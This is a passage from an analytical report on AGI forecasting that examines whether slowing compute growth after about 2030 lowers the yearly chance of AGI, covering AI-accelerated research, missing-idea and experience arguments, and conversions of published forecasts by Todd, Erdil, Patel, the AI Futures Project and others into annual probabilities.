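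Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This suggests the 9% estimate is too high. The best models have been gaining 14 points a year, which at 9% a point would more than triple research productivity in one year. Doubling productivity over the same 14 points would take only about 5% a point, assuming research speeds up in proportion to productivity.

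That assumption may be wrong, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, while Anthropic's estimate implies about 40 times as fast. With so much disagreement, even an accurate survey of researchers' productivity wouldn't settle how strong the feedback is.

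Some of the recent increase also comes from giving agents more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, a rate that can't continue for long because a share can't exceed 100%.

### What full automation could achieve

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation of AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Even the low end would prevent the slowdown. Algorithmic efficiency usually grows 3x a year, and doubling that rate of progress would give 0.95 OOMs a year. Compute growing 1.4x a year would add 0.15, for a total of 1.1 OOMs a year, which is about today's pace. At the median, developers would cover the eight OOMs that remain in Example A in about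 two years. Forethought gives a roughly 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least at first.

These estimates depend on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Economists often describe two such inputs with a formula like this one, in which both start at 1 and have equal weight:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. If compute stays fixed and labour grows without limit, the labour term goes to zero and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, that is 32 times today's pace, close to the 30-fold limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* When ρ is −1, unlimited labour only doubles the pace.

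The data do not show which value is closer to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour replaces compute, using records from four AI companies covering 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even with plenty of compute, a million AI researchers may not be much more useful than a thousand. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some experiments have to wait for the results of others and that researchers must avoid duplicating work. AI agents can share code and notes instantly, so replacing human researchers with them could bring a large one-time gain. After that, progress would depend on how quickly developers find ways for more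 agents to work together usefully.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If coordination improves as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecasts of an explosion in progress still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may make progress permanently faster without any further acceleration. That permanent increase could still cancel the slowdown after 2030.

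Partial automation is less powerful than full automation because the steps that aren't automated limit the gain. Suppose that two steps in training each use half the compute. If AI reduces one step's compute to almost nothing and can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with research whose results take few resources to check.

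They also warn that AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving equally at other work. AGI requires that other work too, so it could still be years away even if AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The 9% and 15% figures rest on a single index of capability, which can't show this uneven improvement.

### Which date comes first

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, and the system can do most of what human researchers do, automation will come before nearly every forecast date for the slowdown. If OpenAI is two years late, automation will come close to when the slowdown is forecast.

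The 2026 measurements make AGI before 2030 plausible but don't establish that it will happen. AI-led work grew very fast, but the remaining tasks are probably harder, so the figures of 46% and 26% can't be extrapolated in a straight line to full automation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that an explosion in AI progress may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

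If AI only partly automates research, progress will be faster both before and after the slowdown. The table uses the earlier formula to show how fast effective compute would eventually grow at different levels of feedback. Compute now grows 4x a year and other research inputs grow 3x. After the slowdown, both grow 1.4x.

| Gain in research productivity per index point | OOMs a year with present growth in inputs | OOMs a year after the slowdown |
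|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| 9% | 2.6 | 0.70 |
| 15% or more | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

Growth would take several years to reach these rates. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, which corresponds to only about 0.9 orders of magnitude, so strong feedback is not yet visible in overall progress.

In each of the first three rows, growth is 3.7 times slower after the slowdown than before. Feedback below the 15% threshold amplifies the growth of compute and staff, so when that growth slows, the amplified growth slows too. The drop would be smaller if feedback strengthened as compute slowed. If feedback rose from 5% to 9% a point, growth would eventually fall from 1.6 to 0.70 OOMs a year, or by a factor of 2.3. The fall might be hard to see for several years because of the usual delays.

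A partial speed-up also makes AGI more likely before 2030, because developers cover more orders of magnitude while compute is still growing fast. If AI can't take over research until the mid-2030s, the annual chance of AGI would fall and then rise again. That could produce the second peak, which the argument's premises don't imply by themselves.

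## Whether more compute is what AGI needs

Growth in compute raises the annual chance of AGI only if compute is what developers lack. They may lack an idea that nobody has had, or experience that AI systems can get only by doing real work. Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil both made similar arguments in 2025. Both have since moved their forecasts earlier, although they think AI systems still lack important abilities.

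### A missing idea

Patel compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a line of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the teacher writes notes for the next one on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they were. Human employees become useful by noticing small things and practising for months, but a user can only give a model better notes. Patel's coding agent would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in 2025, models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

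AI companies were also paying to teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took this as a sign that human-like learning wasn't close, since a model that learned on the job wouldn't need such training. This is weak evidence, because the companies may have wanted something to sell in the meantime. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

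Developers can keep training a model after its release, but this erodes what it has already learned. In a discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that models begin to lose general abilities after several hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, changes the network less, so it preserves more but adds little new knowledge. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, reports that O'Neill also worried that further progress might need a fundamentally new kind of AI, which today's AI might be unable to help invent.

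Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. His new company, Oak Lab, is trying to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He calls the forgetting problem "totally curable" with ideas behind an existing algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If he is right, the ideas for part of what is missing already exist, but somebody still has to make them work at scale.

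A more pessimistic view is that AGI needs many ideas that people haven't found yet. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with fellow researcher Abram, Tsvi argues that evolution found the ideas behind human intelligence through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them. He points out that models need far more data than people do, that they do badly on truly novel tasks, and that a person who knew everything a model knows could do much more with it.

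### Whether ideas come with compute

Abram replies that AI companies have already changed methods twice when the old ones reached their limits. A model trained only to imitate human text can't go far beyond that text. In 2022 OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reasoning training raised it again in 2024. Abram also doubts that models will always need so much data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers matched GPT-2's command of language using about as much text as a person learns from, by making small changes to the transformer and training on the same text more times.

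Tsvi's side could answer that each fix uncovers another obstacle. Abram responds that researchers can fail and try again, so they can deal with obstacles one at a time without first needing a complete theory of intelligence.

Some abilities that seemed to need new ideas have appeared as developers scaled up, as Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, discussed in a March 2025 podcast. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, used to ask the models what would happen if someone stacked objects and then moved them, and newer models increasingly answered correctly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models went from little better than guessing to beating the human experts in about a year. But reasoning training contributed to some of these gains, so bigger models alone don't explain them.

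Erdil was less impressed than Barnett because solving these puzzles had changed the economy so little. He still expected compute to help find whatever was missing, which would be enough for premise 1, because more compute lets researchers run more experiments, discover new methods and then scale them up.

Whether it also supports premise 5 depends on how quickly researchers run out of good experiments. If every experiment were equally likely to produce the missing idea, the chance of finding it each year would depend on the amount of compute used for experiments, not on how fast that amount grows, and would keep rising through the 2030s. The yearly chance falls after 2030 only if good experiments become so scarce that each tenfold increase in the total number tried adds about as much to the chance of success as the last. Ideas in AI seem to get harder to find, but researchers who try a neglected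 approach may still have plenty of easy experiments left.

The transformer's history suggests that compute doesn't determine exactly when an idea arrives. The transformer was invented in 2017, but Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks it could have been invented two years earlier because its main ingredient, attention, was already known. A two-year delay hardly matters to a forecast about a decade. O'Neill's example is a bigger problem for the argument. When DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games, Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to predict the next word in large amounts of text. O'Neill attributes that choice to human intuition, and more experiments with games might never have led to it.

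### Experience from the real world

Even with the right learning method, AI may need practice that developers can't supply in a data centre. Developers got vast amounts of text for free from the web, but Patel points out that there is no comparable archive of people using computers. Practice also gets slower as tasks get longer, since a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

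Sutton and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, argue that an agent has to keep learning from the world because the world is so much more complex than any simulator. They call artificial training data "a big mistake". Beren Millidge, another guest in Patel's September discussion, was asked why superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. He suggested that AI might excel on every test yet never cross the gap between simulations and reality.

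On this view, progress depends on how widely companies use AI. Once models can learn on the job, Patel expects copies in different jobs to pool what they learn, so that one system in effect learns nearly every job in the economy. He thinks this system could become superintelligent without better algorithms. Developers can get some of this benefit earlier by retraining more often. O'Neill said that Cursor, a coding tool, checks a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. The researchers in the discussion expected the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour.

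AI would keep accumulating experience after compute growth slows. Suppose the amount of work AI does grows 3x a year until 2030 and 1.4x a year after that. Its total experience then grows 2.3x in 2030, 1.8x in 2031 and 1.6x in 2032. If each tenfold increase in experience is equally likely to be enough for AGI, the annual chance of reaching AGI still falls, but gradually over several years.

In absolute terms, however, AI would gain about ten times as much experience in 2035 as in 2029. If AGI needs a fixed number of examples from each job, and every number in a wide range is equally likely, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is higher in the mid-2030s than before 2030.

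### Erdil's case for a longer wait

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put the median date for automating all remote work about 20 years away and gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He based part of his case on revenue. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year in jobs they could do remotely. If the chip designer Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years.

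He expected it to take much longer, because industries growing that fast usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. Nvidia's revenue had also been growing by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. But the revenue test sets a late date for AGI, because a system that could do the work would count as AGI before customers had paid $20 trillion for it.

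#### How much compute the work would take

In his second argument, Erdil expects that running AI will take at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces. His benchmark is the brains of all 8 billion people alive, which together perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second if each performs 10¹⁵. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second.

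If that stock kept growing 3.3x a year, it would match the world's brains in 2031. If it instead grew 3.3x in 2025, followed Dylan Patel's forecast of chip supply until 2030, and then grew 1.4x to 1.5x a year, it would match them between 2038 and 2040. So even on Erdil's view, the slowdown would delay automation by seven to nine years.

The benchmark depends heavily on whose brains are counted. If only people who do remote work are included, and they are a tenth of the world's population, the chips match their brains in about 2032, even with the slowdown.

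#### How many abilities are missing

Erdil also thinks AI still lacks many of the abilities that make people useful at work, and that these are the hardest to reproduce. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude more compute and better software to go from club-level chess to world champion level. Such a wide gap between people suggests that evolution never made humans good at chess, so it was relatively easy for computers to overtake them. Nearly everyone can carry out a plan and adapt it when something goes wrong, which suggests that this ability has been under selection for a long time.

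Models in early 2025 were still bad at it. In one test, they had to find a password hidden in one of several numbered files, and opening a file cost a dollar. They were told that if any file was empty, so were all the files with lower numbers. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random.

Barnett thought AI might have only two or three areas of ability left to learn, since it had learned game playing, language and mathematical reasoning, each within about a decade. Erdil replied that those three took an increase of about nine orders of magnitude in compute, and that developers couldn't add nine more at the same speed. At three orders of magnitude per area and the growth rates in Example A, AI would learn the next area in 2029, a second in 2038 and a third in 2050. If the nine orders count hardware alone, each area after 2030 could take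 20 years.

Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that he wants to see an AI do "literally everything" that people can do remotely. His argument for a long wait is therefore weaker if AGI only has to do almost all cognitive tasks.

#### The forecasts he has revised

In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a median estimate of 40 years for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. By March 2025 he gave 30 years for AI that could do any remote job, and in April he gave 20. In November 2026 he put full automation at 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The definitions differ slightly, but the implied date has moved from about 2063 to 2040 in three years.

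Erdil told Barnett that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. He had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He considered his error about revenue more important. In 2023 he thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years, but OpenAI and Anthropic both passed $30 billion within three years.

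Barnett asked why someone who kept shortening his forecast shouldn't "just update all the way". Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He has since shortened his forecast twice more, which makes Barnett's point harder to dismiss, because forecasters should be able to correct a mistake they can see themselves repeating.

### The record in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that current methods can produce new work. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won Olympiad gold in 2025. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts how a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in autumn 2026. Tsvi's claim that models do badly on novel tasks no longer holds for well-defined mathematics.

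The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of being able to "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees but says AI research doesn't need those abilities much, because a method that makes models better is valuable even if it adds nothing to theory. But when Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, they produced methods far worse than the one humans had devised, even though they had a clear score to improve. Finding methods may be harder than Patel's comparison with mathematics suggests.

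In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still doubts that models learn well on the job. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects automated AI researchers to find what is missing. His change of mind therefore depends on AI automating research, and anyone who doubts that it will can keep his original objection.

Erdil had said that AI playing unfamiliar video games well would change his mind, and AI has since become much better at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because it puts models in environments they have never seen, whereas players have written a lot about Slay the Spire. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports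 that the model scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

The shortage of recorded computer use hasn't stopped progress either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Results from real work are less impressive. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work has 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65% in October. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, still short of the standard for employees on every task. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble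 picking out the main findings. These are failures of judgement, as Erdil would have predicted, but the score rose 17 points in a month, which doesn't suggest that progress on them has stalled.

Tests of long software tasks show a similar contrast. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the estimate had already risen from about five hours to twelve, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of such tests with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's managed. Agents are improving at both the tests and real jobs, but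 the tests may leave out something that the jobs require.

### How each view changes the annual chance

Suppose AGI needs one breakthrough, and breakthroughs arrive at random about once every ten years, however fast compute is growing. This is roughly how often Todd counts fundamental advances in AI. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after t years is then:

probability of no AGI = e^(−t/10)

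The annual chance is 9.5% in every year, so nothing special happens in 2030. If AGI needs three such breakthroughs, one after another, the probability becomes:

probability of no AGI = e^(−t/10) × (1 + t/10 + t²/200)

The annual chance now starts close to zero and rises for decades, because developers become more likely to have already made the first two breakthroughs. The table starts both cases at the beginning of 2026 and compares them with Example A.

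| What AGI needs | Annual chance in 2029 | In 2030 | In 2040 | Median date if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute alone (Example A) | 11.1% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 2046 |
| One breakthrough | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2036 |
| Three breakthroughs in turn | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2052 |
| Even odds on compute alone or one breakthrough | 10.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 2040 |

The last row is for someone who can't decide between the first two views. Their estimate of the annual chance of AGI falls by about 40% in 2030, compared with 70% for someone who is sure that compute is enough. Doubts about premise 1 therefore make the drop smaller but don't eliminate it.

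Erdil's figures give an even flatter curve. In March 2025 he put the chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade at 15%, and his median estimate for when AI could automate any remote job was 30 years away. If both figures described the same event, the annual chance would be about 3% until 2030 and 2% for the next 25 years. He and Barnett agreed that the limits on compute growth concentrated the probability of AGI in the early years. But Erdil didn't expect AGI in those years, because AI still lacked so many abilities.

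Breakthroughs probably won't arrive at a constant rate. One per decade may be too optimistic for the 2030s, when compute and the research workforce grow more slowly. Cheaper compute would push the rate up. If price-performance keeps improving 1.4x a year, an experiment that costs $100 million in 2030 will cost about $3.5 million in 2040. If algorithms also improve 1.4x a year, it will cost about $120,000.

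Universities and small companies could then afford experiments that only a few leading companies can run in 2030. If AGI depends on somebody trying an unpopular approach, as Sutton is doing, these experiments could keep the annual chance of reaching AGI steady through the 2030s even while the largest training runs grow slowly. They would help much less if the missing idea works only at a scale that nobody has reached by 2030.

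## The probabilities forecasters have published

Forecasters who accept the argument should give AGI a noticeably lower annual chance after about 2030 than before. Few of them publish annual chances. They usually give the probability that AGI arrives by one or two dates, which converts to an average for the period between the dates:

average annual chance = 1 − (probability of no AGI at the end ÷ probability of no AGI at the start)^(1/years)

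Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by one date and a 60% chance of arriving by a date ten years later. The probability of no AGI halves, from 80% to 40%, so the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already arrived, averages 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7%. The total probability of arrival rises by an average of four percentage points a year. If the annual chance stays constant, that yearly rise shrinks as the probability of no AGI falls, so a forecast can look heavily weighted towards the 2020s without any drop in the annual chance.

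### Todd's three scenarios

In October 2026, Todd put 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, and 30% on a medium one, in which this happens before 2036. The other 30% covers everything else, including a wait of decades. 80,000 Hours gives these figures assuming no major pause in AI development.

Todd doesn't say exactly when the fast scenario ends. If it runs to the end of 2029, the probability that transformative AI hasn't arrived falls from 100% to 60% in three and a quarter years, which implies a 15% chance of arrival each year. That probability then halves to 30% over the next six years, which implies an 11% chance each year. The annual chance therefore falls by a quarter, although Todd writes that it "decreases substantially" if developers miss the 2028–2032 window.

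The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the fast scenario ends a year earlier, the annual chance falls from 20% to 9%, and if it ends a year later, the annual chance rises from 11% to 13%. The annual chance also rises if ten percentage points move from the fast scenario to the medium one. Todd says his figures can easily move by 25 points depending on the day.

Todd's numbers fit the gradual slowdown he describes, in which progress could become about three times slower. Suppose the annual chance of transformative AI follows the speed of progress, which falls evenly to a third of its present level between 2030 and 2036. Transformative AI then has a 28% chance of arriving in those six years, close to Todd's 30%. If progress instead slowed threefold all at once in 2030, the chance would be only 16%. On the gradual path, the annual chance falls to 5% by 2036, so the average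 for 2030–2035 doesn't show most of the decline.

Todd gives no dates for the remaining 30% of the probability. If half of it fell in the 20 years after 2035, the annual chance of AGI in that period, given that it had not yet arrived, would average 3.4%. His forecast may therefore imply a large drop in the annual chance, but the drop would not be complete until the mid-2030s.

### The AI Futures Project

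The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts for several milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using it. Another is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a stricter test than this report's definition of AGI.

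Three members of the group, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), prefer to forecast the automated coder by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo puts the speed-up at 2x, expects the excess over 1x to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder would bring a 20x speed-up. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. Extrapolations of revenue and of time horizons gave similar dates.

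Brendan Halstead puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. These figures convert to an annual chance of 24% until 2030 and 13% for the next five years, a fall of 45%.

Slower compute growth may explain only part of that fall. With Halstead's settings, the group's model gave probabilities of 70% and nearly 90%, which imply annual chances of 30% and then just under 20%, a fall of about a third. He lowered both probabilities because the model seemed too confident, which made the fall larger. Each year without AGI is evidence that it is hard to build, so doubts like his make the annual chance fall over time even if compute keeps growing at the same rate. The same effect could explain part of the fall in any of these forecasts.

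An automated coder also isn't AGI. If AGI follows a year or more later, some of its probability moves past 2030, so Halstead's annual chance of AGI probably falls by less than his annual chance of an automated coder does.

The AI Futures Project's full distributions have one peak and a long tail. The group told a reader that its uncertainty spreads over more years in the tail, partly because its forecasting model has compute and human labour growing more slowly in later years, as in premise 3.

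#### How quickly the forecasts move

The group has changed its dates several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The August update made only small changes.

The November update was much more dramatic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7x. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

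All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They count it as having arrived when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Their simple extrapolations of different trends give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much.

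Over less than 14 months, that is an annual chance of 31–60%. If the annual chance stayed that high until 2030, there would be a 6–30% chance of still having no such AI. The group wrote the update quickly and says its modelling may contain errors. The update's summary gives no figures for the years after 2030, so the new forecast doesn't show how far the annual chance would fall.

Mowshowitz (2026) reacted more cautiously in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were belatedly accepting evidence that had been available for months. If so, the jump between August and November reflects how forecasters revise their views more than what changed in those three months.

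### A forecast based on running out of compute

One participant in a 2025 online discussion, who reasoned much as Nesov does, put the chance of AGI at 10% for 2025–2027, 30% by about 2030, and another 50% for 2030–2045. The participant assigned the remaining 20% to later dates, partly because governments or companies might agree to a pause.

The commenter expected compute to grow 100-fold before about 2030 and then take 15 years to grow another 1,000-fold. Growth would slow from about 0.4 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, so the probability assigned to each year falls from six percentage points to 3.3. But the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already rises slightly, from an average of 7% from 2025 through 2029 to 8% from 2030 through 2044. It rises because only 70% of the probability is left by 2030, and the commenter places most of that on the next three orders of magnitude.

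The annual chance does drop when measured over shorter periods. It is 3% in 2025–2027 and 12% in 2028–2029, and the commenter's median of about 2034 implies roughly 7% a year for the early 2030s, about 40% below the peak. The commenter also expected developers to use the 2030s for routine engineering work they hadn't had time for during the scale-up, which keeps the annual chance from falling as far as growth in compute does.

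### Forecasting platforms and surveys

About 2,000 people have contributed to a forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* reports that the forecast in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. These figures imply an annual chance of 7–9% in the first period, depending on when in 2029 it ends, and about 10% over the next four years, so the annual chance stays level or rises. The median date was still February 2033 in early September, according to a reader's comment on a post by the AI Futures Project.

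The Metaculus forecast is an imperfect test of the argument. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotics, which lags behind other AI, but doesn't require the ability to complete long independent projects or produce new scientific insights. Progress in robotics may not follow the growth of training compute closely, so the forecast could stay smooth even if its contributors expected progress in purely cognitive AI to slow around 2030. The contributors are also unusually interested in AI, so they may not represent forecasters in general.

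Experts in a broader survey expect AGI much later. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median forecast is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the annual chance were constant, a median of 2050 would imply a chance of nearly 3% a year, or about 9% by the end of 2029. Todd thinks putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% is clearly overconfident.

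Probabilities for several dates can show whether the annual chance of AGI changes in 2030, which a single median can't. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a small group of experts estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. They gave 3% by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and 85% by 2100. These forecasts imply an annual chance of 0.4% until 2030, 2.8% for the next 20 years and 2.5% after that.

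This is the reverse of what the argument predicts, though the forecasts predate ChatGPT and most would surely be different now. One would expect such forecasts from people who thought that AI was still several major steps away from AGI and that the late 2020s were too early for the growth of compute to matter much.

### Patel and Greenblatt

Patel gave a probability for AGI in the same 2025 interview in which he said scaling would run out by 2028 or 2030. Limitless Podcast, the Bankless show that published the interview, gives his figure as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, which averages about 6% a year. If the annual chance fell in 2030 to a third of its earlier level, his 60% would require about a 40% chance of AGI before 2030.

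In the same year, he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job by 2032, which comes closer to the drop he described. If such a system counts as AGI, the annual chance is 9% until the end of 2032 and 3% from then until the end of 2040. That threefold fall justifies the word "craters", although it comes in 2033 instead of 2030. But if AGI requires more than learning on the job, he should have given it less than a 50% chance by 2032, and the fall would be smaller.

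Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If "expects" means a probability of at least 50%, the annual chance until then is at least 16–20%, depending on whether 2030 is included. Without a figure for later years, it is unclear whether he still expects the annual chance to drop.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has also published near-term forecasts. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. The new estimate is equivalent to about 12% a year from the spring of 2026. In an earlier post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Both forecasts end before the slowdown is supposed to begin.

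### How the numbers compare with the argument

The table includes every forecast above that covers both periods, and Erdil's figures from March 2025. In the conversion, "by" a year usually means by the end of that year. Halstead's dates are both in January, and the commenter's are the starts of 2030 and 2045.

| Forecast | Milestone | Published probabilities | Annual chance in the first period | Annual chance in the second period | Change |
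|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects, no major pause | 40% by 2029 (assumed date), 70% by 2035 | 15% | 11% | Down 25% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder, no deliberate slowdown | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 24% | 13% | Down 45% |
| Patel, 2025 | Learning on the job, then AGI | 50% by 2032, 60% by 2040 | 9% | 3% | Down 70% |
| Erdil, March 2025 | AI that matches the brain, then AI that can do any remote job | 15% by 2029, 50% by 2055 | 3% | 2% | Down 40% |
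| Commenter, 2025 | AGI | 30% by 2030, 80% by 2045 | 7% | 8% | Up slightly |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 7–9% | 10% | Level or up |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AGI, as judged by Bostrom | 3% by 2030, 46% by 2050 | 0.4% | 2.8% | Up sevenfold |

Of the forecasters who endorse the argument in words, only Patel gives probabilities that show a drop as large as his language suggests, and they do so only because he treats two milestones as one. Todd's probabilities fit the gradual slowdown he describes better than his claim of a substantial fall. Halstead's show a clear drop, but for a milestone that should come before AGI. Erdil's probabilities fall by a similar proportion from a much lower starting point, and they combine two milestones, as Patel's do.

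A proponent's probabilities can reasonably fall less than growth in compute does. A gradual slowdown leaves several years of fairly fast progress after 2030, and in Todd's medium scenario developers automate coding during those years. Both points are consistent with the argument, but they leave little support for the phrase "this decade or bust".

None of these forecasts has two peaks. Todd's, Halstead's and the commenter's put the most probability per year on the late 2020s and less afterwards, while the tournament experts put the most on 2030–2050. Most of the published figures cover periods of four years or longer, so a short dip around 2030 followed by a recovery might not show up in them.

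## Observations that would confirm or refute the argument

Critics can fairly ask what would refute the argument, since it appears to fit any outcome. If AGI arrives by 2030, supporters can say they gave that a high chance, and if it doesn't, they can say that developers missed the window and that the wait may be long.

The arrival date alone is a poor test of the argument. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030. In Example A, where the annual chance drops to about 3%, the chance that the next three years also pass without AGI is 91%. If AGI instead needs a single breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, that chance is 74%. Three more years without AGI would therefore favour the argument over the single-breakthrough view by only about 1.2 to 1.

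AGI in those three years would count against Example A by nearly 3 to 1. It would not count against the version in which growth tapers off from 2030 to 2036, because that version gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in those three years, slightly more than the breakthrough view does.

If AGI arrived before 2030, a forecaster who had given that a 67% chance would gain credibility over one who had given it 12.5%. But the claim that the annual chance later falls would remain untested, because nobody would learn what the chance would have been in 2033.

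The premises are easier to test, because most of them concern growth rates that people can measure every year.

### What would refute each premise

Premise 3, the limit on growth after about 2030, fails if compute is still growing several-fold a year in 2032 and nobody has built AGI. Such growth after AGI wouldn't refute the premise, because revenue from AI that did most of the world's cognitive work could pay for an enormous number of chips.

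A supporter could respond to that failure by moving the window to 2035. Growth this fast has to end eventually, so premise 3 can be refuted only if it includes a date.

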